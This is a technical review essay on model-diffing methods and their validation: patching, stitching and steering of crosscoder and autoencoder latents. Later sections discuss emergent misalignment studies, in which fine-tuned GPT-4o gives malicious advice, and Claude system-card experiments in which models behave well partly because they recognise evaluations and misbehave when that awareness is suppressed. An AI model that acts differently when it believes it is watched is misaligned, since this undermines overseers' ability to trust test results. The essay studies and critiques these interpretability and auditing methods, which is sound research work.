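To test the two methods of ranking latents, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest norm scores in each crosscoder and patched the top and bottom halves separately. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. When the L1 latents were ranked by Latent Scaling instead, the top half nearly matched the BatchTopK result. This is good support for the earlier diagnosis of artefacts, because Latent Scaling measures only how well a latent fits the activations and this test measures the effect on the output. The L1 trends also held on 700,000 tokens of other conversations, although other models had written the responses in them.

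Crediting the 50% to "chat-only" latents would be wrong. Only 134 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder have a norm score of at least 0.9, so more than 1,400 of the 1,588 latents in the top half fall below that threshold. Many of them presumably represent concepts that the base model has in a weaker form.

The exact formula matters for such latents. Minder and colleagues print it without b_j, adding f_j c_j to the base activation. This makes little difference if b_j is close to zero. But a latent with a norm score of 0.7 has a base direction b_j 60% as long as its chat direction c_j, so if the two point the same way, adding the full chat contribution would bring the concept to 160% of its strength in the chat model. Their description of the All condition, however, implies subtracting the base contribution. If the code for the two halves follows the printed formula, the overshoot is worse for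 the bottom half, and the formula accounts for part of the contrast between 50% and 6%.

A much simpler patch did just as well. Of the chat-only latents, 40% fire mainly on template tokens, the special tokens that mark chat turns. Minder and colleagues used the chat model's complete activation at every template token and the base model's activation everywhere else. The remaining KL divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 on the early tokens, equal to or slightly better than the result for the most chat-specific half of the latents. The averages leave out the first word of each response because the chat model predicts it directly from the last template token, so the divergence there would be almost zero. The patch can affect later words because attention heads in the remaining layers attend to the template tokens. It shows without any dictionary that much of the difference lies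 at those tokens, but like any patch of whole activations, it can't show which concepts are involved.

### Autoencoders trained on the difference

The same team's autoencoder for the difference h_chat − h_base did better than the crosscoder in this test. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that the autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap and its error closed 30%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction and error each closed 60%.

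The difference autoencoder did this while explaining less of the variance in its own training data (82%) than an autoencoder trained on the chat model's activations (91%). The researchers suggest that part of the difference between the two models is noise that doesn't affect behaviour, and that the difference autoencoder ignores it. They also compared patches that used only the most chat-specific latents, as measured by Latent Scaling. The crosscoder and the chat autoencoder levelled off at around 10–20% of the gap, while the difference autoencoder closed between 40% and 60%. Because the difference autoencoder had many more latents that met the thresholds, they repeated the test with a smaller one that had only 2,304 latents in total. Patching with all of them still closed 82% of the gap.

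Some of this advantage comes from the training objective, because a difference autoencoder learns to reconstruct h_chat − h_base, which is exactly the vector the patch needs to supply. A perfect one would close 100% of the gap even if none of its latents meant anything to a person. A useful comparison would be with the principal components of the difference, using as many numbers per token as the autoencoder has active latents. If they also closed 88% of the gap, the reason to prefer the sparse latents would have to be that they are easier to understand, and the researchers did find them highly interpretable.

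Training on the difference also discards information. A concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0 in the base model produces the same difference as one with strengths 3 and 2. We need Latent Scaling, or another method that examines the two original activations, to tell whether a concept is new in the chat model or only stronger there.

The post also mentions concurrent work by Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, who start from the tokens where the two models' predictions diverge most and then find the latents that most reduce the gap on those tokens. Of the variants described here, this comes closest to testing whether representational differences explain behavioural ones, because it selects cases by how much the models' behaviour differs.

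### Hybrids of base and reasoning models

Instead of probabilities, we can measure the gap in correct answers. Reasoning models, also called thinking models, write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they do much better at mathematics than the base models they come from. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether the base model already has the necessary skills and lacks only the ability to use them at the right time. They built a hybrid as follows:

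1. Sort the sentences of a thinking model's reasoning into a small number of categories, using a sparse autoencoder with between 5 and 50 latents.
2. For each category, train a vector that makes the base model continue a text as the thinking model did when we add it to the base model's activations.
3. Train one general vector on randomly chosen stretches of reasoning, to capture features that all of it shares, such as writing in the first person.
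4. Let the base model solve new problems. The thinking model reads along, and its activations determine which category's vector to add.

This is steering rather than patching, because no activations of the thinking model enter the base model, but the outcome is again the share of a gap that the intervention closes. The best result came from the base model Qwen2.5-32B and the thinking model QwQ-32B on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The table includes three control versions of the hybrid, with shares calculated from their accuracies.

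| Version | Accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector and random directions | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector and randomly chosen categories | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| Thinking model | 86.4% | 100% |

The controls support a weaker version of Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion that training mainly teaches thinking models when to use skills the base model already has. A single general vector, with no information about which kind of reasoning step is due, accounts for well over half of the gap. Choosing the right category at the right time scores 6.6 percentage points higher than choosing at random, a difference of about 33 problems out of 500. This effect is probably real, but differences of a few points between runs need caution, because the same base model got a different score (59.4%)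 on the same benchmark in another of the paper's comparisons.

The thinking model contributes more than the timing of the steering. At each steered position, the hybrid tries several strengths of the vector and keeps the token to which the thinking model assigns the highest probability. Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors can't hold enough information to supply the answers to hundreds of problems. That seems right, but this selection gives the thinking model a second way to influence the text. To measure how much the selection contributes, a control could keep it and replace the vectors with other sources of variation.

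The share of the gap closed varied widely among the other pairs. On MATH500, it was 57–58% for two larger pairs whose thinking models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, 18% for a small pair and 3.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, whose score rose from 27.8% to 29.6%, compared with 79.8% for its thinking counterpart. The share can also be large because the gap is small. On GSM8K, which has easier problems, one hybrid closed 82% of a gap of 2.2 points.

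### Stitching together models with different architectures

Copying activations directly makes no sense if two models have layers of different sizes or were trained separately. Model stitching deals with this by adding a small map between them. The first layers of Model A process the input, the map converts the result into Model B's format, and the remaining layers of Model B produce the output. Only the map is trained. If the stitched network works well, researchers usually conclude that A's representation contains what B's later layers need.

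The strictness of this test depends on what the map is trained to do. Task-loss matching trains it so that the stitched network gives the correct answers, or Model B's answers. Direct matching trains it to reproduce Model B's activations where the two models are joined. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, training on outputs can be too lenient, because the map can exploit irregularities in how the models reach their decisions. Direct matching can be too strict, because it also penalises errors in directions that the later layers ignore. The paper proposes a compromise that trains the map to reproduce the activations in Model B's later layers, up to the one before the output.

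*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) states the main objection in its title. This could happen with the bird classifiers if Model A represents only the barred tail, while Model B decides by the wing pattern and open sky, as before. A map can convert the tail coefficient into a wing-pattern coefficient and set the sky coefficient to zero. On the same 100 photographs as in the replacement example, the stitched network then labels every bird correctly, even though Model A represents neither of the features that Model B uses. Model B on its own labels only 80 correctly, so it disagrees with the stitched network on the other 20. This disagreement can't be seen from the stitched network's accuracy alone, so we should compare its labels with Model B's on each input.

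The map can also learn to do part of the task itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring this effect by stitching from a network with random weights. If a map from the random network does nearly as well as a map from Model A, then the Model A map's success is little evidence of what Model A has learned.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports a more serious problem with task-loss matching. Any sensible measure should find a layer at least as similar to itself as to any other layer, but task-loss matching rated some layers as less similar to themselves than to others. The paper traces this to maps that produce activations far outside the range that the receiving layers normally get, which happened even when the stitched layers had identical architectures. Direct matching produced ordinary activations whenever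 a match was possible. The paper notes that it isn't clear how general these problems are. Checking for them takes a lot of computation, as one of its tables required training 22,880 maps.

### Patches that use dormant pathways

Patches between a base model and its fine-tuned version can also produce unusual activations, even though they involve no trained map. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a single direction can change a model's output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

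Suppose a layer computes two numbers: a, which is 1 for dangerous requests and −1 for harmless ones, and b, which is always 0. The output depends only on b, so the layer encodes danger but this information doesn't affect the output. Now suppose we patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a dangerous request into a harmless one. The two activations, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference that lies along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the harmless activation gives (0, 1). The output changes because b is now 1, a value it never has for a real request. The patch itself created this connection between danger and the output, so we would be wrong to conclude that the diagonal direction carries information about danger to the output in the unpatched model.

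The remedy is to patch only b, the part that the output depends on. In the example, this doesn't change the output, because b is 0 for both requests. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found that the effect also disappeared in real models when they patched only the relevant part of a direction, and they consider this a convincing reason to distrust explanations based on such directions.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes their conclusion at length, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda themselves call the term "illusory" more tenuous in some cases. They also say it isn't clear that an explanation in terms of whole components should take precedence over one in terms of directions. A small change to the example shows why it is difficult to divide effects strictly into real and illusory. If b is 0.2 for dangerous requests and −0.2 for harmless ones, the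 output depends on danger and changes by 0.4 between the two. The diagonal patch changes it by 1.2. The direction therefore has a real effect that the patch exaggerates threefold, and it is more useful to measure how large the effect is when the two numbers change together as they do on real inputs.

Whole-activation patches are safer in this respect because replacing everything at one layer and at every position with the chat model's activations gives the chat model's later layers their normal input. Patching only selected latents produces a mixture of base and chat activations that neither model would compute. The risk is smaller than in the example because a crosscoder learns its directions by reconstructing real activations, but some risk remains.

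The None condition has a related problem, since it feeds base activations to layers trained on chat activations. Minder and colleagues observed that the chat model's activations are larger overall. Multiplying the base activations by a constant might therefore close part of the gap without adding any concept. Checking this requires no new method, and the result would be a better baseline than None.

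### Changed answers and matched controls

As with the bird labels, a patch can close most of the gap in KL divergence without changing any decision. Suppose the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 90% and "Sure" 10%, and the version with unmodified base activations gives them 55% and 45%. A patch that moves these to 75% and 25% reduces the divergence from 0.41 to 0.09, closing 77% of the gap, but "Sorry" was already the most likely word. If the unmodified base activations instead give 45% and 55%, a patch that moves these to 52% and 48% closes only 25% of the gap, yet it changes the most likely word from "Sure" to "Sorry". A study meant to explain decisions should also report how often the patch changes the top choice to the chat model's, counting only the positions where the top choices differed before the patch.

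The comparison between the top and bottom halves of the latents also needs a stricter control. Both halves contain the same number of latents, but they may change the activations by different amounts. In both crosscoders, Minder and colleagues found that latents specific to one model often fire more frequently than shared ones. The top half might therefore do better partly because it is active more often and moves the activations further. Three controls would help:

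- **Random latents of equal norm:** draw the same number of latents from the rest of the dictionary, matched for how often they fire. At each token, rescale their combined contribution to the length of the original patch.
- **Random directions of equal norm:** replace the patch with a random vector of the same length. This is easier to beat, because in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/48 with any direction that matters.
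- **Shuffled activations:** keep the selected latents but take their activations from another conversation, again with the length adjusted. This tests whether the latents have to be active at the right time, much as the random categories do in the reasoning hybrid.

Each control needs many random draws so that we can compare the selected latents with the full range of random results. If random latents of equal norm usually closed 40% of the gap on the early tokens, the 50% closed by the top half would be unimpressive. If they usually closed 5%, or widened the gap, most of the 50% would be due to which latents were chosen.

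Finally, the patched model should write its own responses. In the KL-gap experiment it always continues the chat model's text, so an early mistake can't affect what follows. For refusals, we could collect requests that the chat model refuses but the version with base activations answers, then count how many the patched model refuses when it writes the whole response.

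## Does steering a model-specific feature produce the expected behaviour?

In a steering test, the model writes its own responses. Researchers take a latent flagged in a comparison of two models, add its direction to one model's activations while that model answers a set of prompts, and check whether the answers change as expected from the latent's label. This has become a common way to validate latents found by model diffing, partly because it needs only one of the two models at a time.

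### Adding and subtracting a direction

Let h be the activation vector at one layer and d the latent's direction. Steering replaces h with

h + αd,

usually at every token, and the later layers run as normal. A positive α adds the direction and a negative α subtracts it. A second language model then acts as a judge and rates each response, both for the behaviour of interest and for coherence, because a large α turns the text into nonsense.

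If adding the latent's direction makes a model praise a government, the direction can produce praise, but the model's ordinary praise might still come from somewhere else. To find out, we have to remove the latent. If the praise disappears, it depended on the latent. If it remains, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have a second way of producing the same answer.

Most of the experiments below subtract a latent's direction rather than remove it, and a fixed subtraction can suppress behaviour that the latent never caused. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever x + y exceeds 2, where x is the latent's activation and y is the contribution of everything else. If x is 0 and y is 3, the model refuses even though the latent is inactive. Subtracting 5 from x brings the total to −2 and stops the refusal, although setting x to zero would have changed nothing.

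### Latents reserved for one model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used steering to check differences between models with different architectures. Their modified crosscoder, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), divides its latents before training into one group for Model A, one for Model B and one for both. A latent reserved for Model A is computed from only Model A's activations and helps reconstruct only those, so its direction in Model B is exactly zero.

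An ordinary crosscoder rarely finds latents that are entirely exclusive to one model, because it is biased towards shared latents. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had a Qwen direction about an eighth as long as their Llama direction.

A drawback of reserving latents is that researchers must choose the number of model-specific latents in advance. A DFC trained on two identical models would still have its reserved latents, and they would have to represent something. In a synthetic test, the DFC found more of the true differences than an ordinary crosscoder, but it generally reported more false ones too. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the additional false differences because missing a difference is worse than reporting a spurious one in a safety audit, and later tests can filter out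 the spurious ones.

The DFC for Llama and Qwen had 131,072 latents, with exclusive partitions of 5%, and was trained on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. Latents were chosen for steering because their automatically generated descriptions sounded concerning. Most of the model-exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the results below, which cover a few selected latents, can't be generalised to the rest.

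### Chinese and American politics

One of the latents reserved for Qwen appeared to represent alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Qwen normally refuses to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction produced something close to propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. One of the latents reserved for Llama was for American exceptionalism. Adding it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority, but subtracting it had no interpretable effect.

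Jiralerspong and Bricken measured both effects on 30 prompts, with Claude Opus 4.1 as judge. Each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B and found an unexpected latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material.

| Latent | Model | Direction added | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
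| CCP alignment | Qwen3-8B | More pro-government answers | Less censorship |
| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Assertions of American superiority | No interpretable effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Refuses even a sandwich recipe | Attempts the copyrighted text, mostly incoherently |

The American exceptionalism result shows only that the latent can produce the behaviour. Llama's unsteered answer was balanced, so there may have been no such behaviour for suppressing the latent to remove. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post by the same two researchers, describes the latent as controlling Llama's tendency to assert US superiority. That goes further than the evidence, which doesn't show that Llama uses the latent without steering. If it doesn't, the latent can't explain why Llama and Qwen ordinarily answer a question differently.

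The copyright latent comes closer to explaining a difference in decisions. GPT-OSS often refuses requests that the DeepSeek model attempts, and subtracting the latent makes GPT-OSS attempt them too. However, its answers become much less coherent, and in most cases it invents text instead of reciting the original. Subtracting the latent may therefore stop refusals only because it disrupts the model in general. We could test this by subtracting other latents until coherence is equally poor, then checking whether GPT-OSS still refuses.

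Jiralerspong and Bricken also steered the two political latents on prompts about other countries. The models still wrote about the CCP and American exceptionalism. Jiralerspong and Bricken take this as evidence that each latent is specific to one country and doesn't represent propaganda or national pride in general. That interpretation seems right, but the result also shows how forceful the steering was, since a model that used the latent normally would presumably not bring up the CCP when asked about another country.

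Latents for Falun Gong in Qwen and for Native American conflicts in Llama were easy to interpret from the texts that activated them, but steering them had no consistent effect. The latents found also depend somewhat on the training run. Across five DFCs with different seeds and partition sizes, the CCP latent appeared every time and the American exceptionalism latent appeared four times. Narrower latents, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three.

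### The exclusivity score

A reserved latent is exclusive to one model by construction, so Jiralerspong and Bricken needed another way to test whether the other model really has nothing like it. Their exclusivity score doesn't use the crosscoder's matching of the two models:

1. Train a linear map from Model A's activations to Model B's, minimising the squared error.
2. Use the map to carry the latent's direction from Model A into Model B.
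3. Steer Model A with the original direction and Model B with the translated one, on the same generic prompts.
4. Have Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the two models' behaviour from 1 (different) to 5 (identical).
5. Subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means that the effect did not transfer at all. Both political latents and the copyright latent scored 5.

To compare the DFC with an ordinary crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken sampled 500 latents per category (shared, exclusive to Llama, exclusive to Qwen) from each crosscoder. Before scoring, they discarded latents that were inactive, uninterpretable or without a clear steering effect according to Claude. The DFC's exclusive latents mostly scored near 5, while the ordinary crosscoder's exclusive latents split into two groups, with many scoring 1. The shared latents of the two crosscoders scored almost identically.

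The filtering makes sense because a latent that does nothing in its own model has no effect to transfer. But the scores describe only latents that already steer well, so they don't show how many of the reserved latents affect behaviour. Claude also filtered the latents for steering effects and produced the ratings. The researchers checked 25 of the ratings by hand, which would reveal whether Claude had misunderstood the task but is too few to measure its error rate precisely.

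A high score could also mean that the map failed. Minimising squared error makes the map most accurate for the activations that vary most, so it may translate a rare concept badly even if both models have it. The shared latents provide a check, because if many of them also score 5, the map often loses effects that both models can produce. Jiralerspong and Bricken showed that transfer between the models is possible. They took a sycophancy direction that other researchers' method had identified in Llama, translated it through the DFC's shared latents, and got very similar behaviour from Qwen. But their test didn't use the linear map behind the exclusivity score, so it doesn't validate that map.

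The paper calls the score a proxy and limits its claim to representations. A CCP latent exclusive to Qwen means that Llama has no linearly corresponding direction, but Llama may still encode information about the CCP's positions.

### Steering before and after fine-tuning

When one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, researchers can steer both with the same direction. They can add it to the original model to see whether the new behaviour appears, and subtract it from the fine-tuned model to see whether the behaviour goes away.

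Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did this at OpenAI. Emergent misalignment is a surprising effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. After GPT-4o had been through fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of incorrect car maintenance advice, for instance, its suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank. Wang and colleagues searched for the cause as follows:

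1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and record the activations of 2.1 million latents from a sparse autoencoder.
2. Rank the latents by how much their average activation increased after fine-tuning, and keep the top 1,000. The published ranking averages over nine misaligned models.
3. Add each of the 1,000 directions to the original GPT-4o and measure how many answers become misaligned.
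4. For the most promising latents, adjust the strength so that no more than 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten with the strongest effect.

Adding any of these ten latents to the original model produced significant misalignment, and subtracting them from the fine-tuned models reduced it. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others activated on sarcasm.

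Choosing the best ten of 1,000 latents will tend to exaggerate their effect in the original model, since some will have done well on these 44 prompts by luck. The reduction from subtracting them in the fine-tuned models is better evidence because Wang and colleagues selected the latents by the effect of adding them.

Even so, no single latent accounts for the whole change. Adding the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions but did not make it less accurate, while one of the sarcasm latents did cause factual errors. Wang and colleagues compared the latents' effects with the fine-tuned models' behaviour across several kinds of misbehaviour, and no model's pattern matched that of any one latent. Ranking latents by how much their activation increased also leaves out those that fine-tuning weakened. OpenAI's follow-up study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent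 misalignment*, examines the latents whose activation fell most and finds that several represent helpful assistants and are causally linked to aligned behaviour.

### Were the largest differences the causal ones?

Wang and colleagues number each latent by the rank of its increase, so we can see how well the size of a difference predicted its effect. The ten latents that steered misalignment most strongly were numbers 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. The ranking was useful, since it put four of the ten in the top 100 out of 2.1 million, but testing only the nine largest increases would have missed all ten.

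Two of the researchers later tried a more direct way of choosing latents. As Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out, the latents with the largest activation differences need not cause the behaviour. Their alternative, attribution, estimates how much a latent contributed to a particular response. For latent i and a token t in the prompt, it is

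δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d).

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the model's activation at that token, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The vector g is the gradient of the loss, and the loss is higher when the model assigns the response a lower probability. The formula approximates how much the loss would rise if we reset the activation along d to its average.

Suppose one latent has a value of 3 on a prompt and an average of 1, and raising it by 1 lowers the loss by 0.2. Its attribution is 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4. A second latent has a value of 9 and the same average, but changing it doesn't affect the loss, so its attribution is zero. If both latents have a value of 1 in the original model, ranking by activation difference puts the second latent first.

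Dupre la Tour and Mossing took a model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of responses, each with a misaligned and an aligned response to the same prompt. They selected the 100 latents whose attribution differed most between the two responses and compared them with the 100 whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the models towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second experiment, with a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

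The same latent, which responds to provocative political writing, had the highest attribution in both experiments. Adding this latent increased misalignment by 53% in the first experiment and undesirable validation by 40% in the second, and no other latent in either list had a stronger effect. The latents with the largest activation differences were therefore not generally the causal ones. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to be even worse at identifying causal latents after broader training, which changes many behaviours at once.

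Attribution compares two responses from one model, not two models, so a latent could have a high attribution in the misaligned model and be just as active in the original. Such a latent contributes to the behaviour but isn't what changed. Replacing ā in the formula with the original model's activation on the same prompt would combine the two criteria by estimating how much the fine-tuned model's loss on the misaligned response would rise if the latent returned to its original value. Gradient-based estimates are unreliable for large changes, so steering or patching would still have to confirm the result.

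### Evaluation awareness in Claude

Developers have started using these methods before releasing a model and describing the results in its system card, a report published with the model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* is an unusually complete example because it covers both the comparison and the intervention.

Anthropic compared an early snapshot from Claude's later training with the final version. On tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation had increased most. Claude may therefore have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests as artificial. Anthropic then subtracted 14 directions related to this recognition. Four were latents from the comparison, six were latents found in other ways, and four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario"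 and "The following is a real scenario".

In 100 invented scenarios, the unsteered model never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time it remarked that it was being tested. Subtracting any of the 14 directions made these remarks less frequent, and subtracting some of the directions also caused misconduct, in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Ten random latents of the same length caused no misconduct and reduced the remarks by less.

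The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios, so steering with the most effective direction closed most of the gap between the two models. On a test of research sabotage, steering closed very little of the gap. The steered model misbehaved in at most a few of 50 trials, compared with more than 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. On a test involving financial crimes, steering caused no misconduct at all. These results fit Anthropic's conclusion that evaluation awareness accounts for part, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models. Explaining the difference between the two models would also require the steered model to fail in the same scenarios as Claude Sonnet 4.

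Anthropic repeated the steering on Claude Opus 4.5 with somewhat different directions and tests. Steering modestly increased misconduct in automated audits, but random latents had similar, weaker effects, so part of the increase came from steering itself rather than the chosen latents. In some of the other tests, random latents changed the scores as much as the chosen ones did. The Opus 4.5 system card also lists the latents that changed most during training, including one for narrative storytelling that became more active on a blackmail test. Anthropic suggests that the model may have come to treat such scenarios as stories, but says the significance of the trend is unclear and did not test this explanation by steering these latents.

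Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 again includes both model diffing and the suppression of evaluation awareness. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the card's finding that suppression modestly increased some kinds of misconduct, especially cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Another reading, also in the quoted passage, is that the model asks whether a request is a test as part of recognising misuse. If so, it might do the same with real requests, and its good behaviour in tests would be a fair guide to its behaviour in use.

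It is also uncertain what the steering suppresses. Hua argued in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that Anthropic should steer several layers of Opus 4.5 until the model never mentions being tested, which would give more confidence that unspoken awareness was gone too. A reply objected that the same directions might reduce the model's willingness to say controversial things, or its awareness of its own reasons, in which case it would stop mentioning the test while still recognising it.

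### Random directions and natural strengths

In the Claude experiments, comparing against random latents made the finding more convincing for Sonnet 4.5 but removed much of it for Opus 4.5, which shows why a steering result needs a control. But ten random latents are a small sample. Even if none of them has an effect, as many as a quarter of all latents could still have one (at 95% confidence). The random latents were also matched in length only to the ten latents that Anthropic chose for Sonnet 4.5, so they are a poor control for the four directions from contrasting prompts, which had their own lengths.

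Matching vector lengths is not always enough, because researchers often search for the best steering strength. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* limits incoherent answers to 10%, and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same limit to open models, choosing the strength that causes the most misalignment within it. Random latents should get the same search, because otherwise we compare the best of several attempts for one latent with a single attempt for another. Dupre la Tour and Mossing plot the typical range of effects from random latents next to their results, which shows how many of the selected latents fall outside it.

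Random latents are a weak control for testing whether the model-specific part of a concept matters. Shared latents on a related subject would be a better one. If a latent for Chinese politics that Llama and Qwen share also made Qwen more pro-government when added and less censored when subtracted, Qwen's reserved latent would be a less convincing explanation of how Qwen differs from Llama.

The steering strength should also match a change that occurs naturally. Suppose fine-tuning raises a latent's average activation from 1 to 3, but the original model starts to misbehave only when we add 20. The latent can cause misbehaviour, but an increase of 2 probably didn't. A fairer test would raise the latent by 2 in the original model, on the tokens where fine-tuning raised it, and lower it by 2 in the fine-tuned model. The size of the change matters because a latent can become more active without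 the model misbehaving. When Wang and colleagues made only 5% of the fine-tuning data malicious, the toxic persona latent became substantially more active, but the model's misalignment score was still 0%.

Another approach is to check, without steering, whether the latent's natural variation correlates with the behaviour. Anthropic did this with the four latents from the Sonnet 4.5 comparison, using 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned being tested too often. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the latents' activations predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance, and even less well when measured on the prompts alone. At their natural strengths, these latents seem to account for only a small part of why the snapshot misbehaved in some responses and not others, even though subtracting one of them could change what the final model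 did.

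## Can the method recover a difference that was built in on purpose?

To count the differences a method misses and the ones it reports falsely, experimenters build a difference into a pair of models on purpose and check whether the method reports it. Steering a few of Qwen's latents can't provide either count. Nobody has a complete list of the ways Qwen differs from Llama, so steering can't show how many real differences the crosscoder missed. It also can't show how many of the other reported differences are false, because a latent that fails to steer may still be unique to one model.

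Suppose two models have 2,048 concepts between them, of which 102 are exclusive to one model and 1,946 are shared. Two invented methods each produce a list of exclusive concepts:

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts reported as exclusive | 80 | 150 |
| Correct reports | 70 | 95 |
| Share of the 102 exclusive concepts found | 69% | 93% |
| False reports, as a share of all reports | 13% | 37% |
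| False reports, as a share of the 1,946 shared concepts | 0.5% | 2.8% |

The last two rows are different measures of the same mistakes. Method 2 wrongly reports fewer than 3% of the shared concepts, but shared concepts are so much more common than exclusive ones that these mistakes make up 37% of its list. The 37% is the more useful figure for anyone who has to check the list by hand.

### Synthetic activations

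Experimenters have the most control if they leave out the neural networks and generate the activations themselves. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which reserves some latents for each model, on data with the proportions in the table. They generated the data as follows:

1. Draw 2,048 random directions of length 1 in a space of 256 dimensions, one for each concept. Assign 2.5% of the concepts to Model A alone, 2.5% to Model B alone and the rest to both.
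2. For each data point, switch on a small random set of concepts, each with a random strength between 0 and 1. Some concepts are more common than others, and some tend to occur together.
3. Add up the active concepts that Model A has, each multiplied by its strength, and add a little noise. The result is Model A's activation vector.
4. Do the same for Model B, but first pass all the directions through a random linear map and a shift. This imitates two architectures with unrelated coordinates.

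There are eight times as many concepts as dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap and the crosscoder has to separate them. A latent counts as recovering a concept if their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.8. Two random directions in 256 dimensions usually have a similarity within about 0.06 of zero, so a match this close is very unlikely to occur by chance.

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the DFC and two baselines on 800 million pairs of activations and averaged the results over five random seeds. One baseline was an ordinary crosscoder, whose latents counted as exclusive to a model if that model's direction made up more than 80% of the combined length of the two models' directions. The other, the Designated Shared Feature crosscoder, reserved 10% of its latents for what the models have in common. These latents had the same direction in both models and could be active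 more often than the rest, which should leave the rest free to represent differences.

The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either of the other two crosscoders, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which Jiralerspong and Bricken think is the most realistic case. All three crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC. This fits the ordinary crosscoder's bias towards shared latents.

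The second rival method was at a disadvantage in this test. Giving a latent the same direction in both models makes sense for a base model and its fine-tuned version, because many directions change little. In the synthetic data, a random map relates each shared concept's directions in Model A and Model B, so no single direction fits both. Outperforming this method is therefore weaker evidence for the DFC than outperforming the ordinary crosscoder.

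The DFC also usually had a higher rate of false reports. Some of its reserved latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept at all. Reserving too many latents makes some of these errors unavoidable. If a DFC reserves 100 latents for a model with 51 exclusive concepts, and each concept uses only one latent, then at least 49 of the reserved latents will not represent an exclusive concept.

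### Is it worth accepting more false reports?

Jiralerspong and Bricken accept false positives in order to miss fewer real differences, and rely on later tests to remove many of the errors. Latents that match no concept may be hard to interpret, which would reveal them as errors, and steering can rule out others.

This argument depends on how well the later tests work, and the comparison of Llama with Qwen gives some indication. The table shows how many of the reserved latents remained after each step. A latent counts as interpretable if Claude Opus 4.1, given the latent's description, could tell texts that activate it from random texts at least 80% of the time.

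| Latents remaining | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the model | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active | 5,178 | 5,929 |
| Active and interpretable | 4,133 | 5,129 |
| Flagged by Claude as potentially important | 351 | 251 |

Checking interpretability left more than 9,000 latents, so it didn't narrow the search much. The check can't remove a latent for a shared concept that the DFC has wrongly put in the exclusive group, because that latent is as easy to interpret as a truly exclusive one.

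Most of the 602 flagged latents concern general safety topics. Both models' reserved groups include latents for hacking, explicit sexual content, violence, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety training. Llama and Qwen refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken regard these latents as likely false positives, though they suggest the models might produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

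The exclusivity score, which tests whether a latent's steering effect carries over to the other model, doesn't solve the problem either. A random sample of latents with the highest possible score includes one for hiking trails in Llama and one for leap years in Qwen. Both models can presumably represent both concepts. The scores may be correct in the narrow sense that no linear map carries the latent's direction over to the other model, but that doesn't establish a difference an auditor would want to know about.

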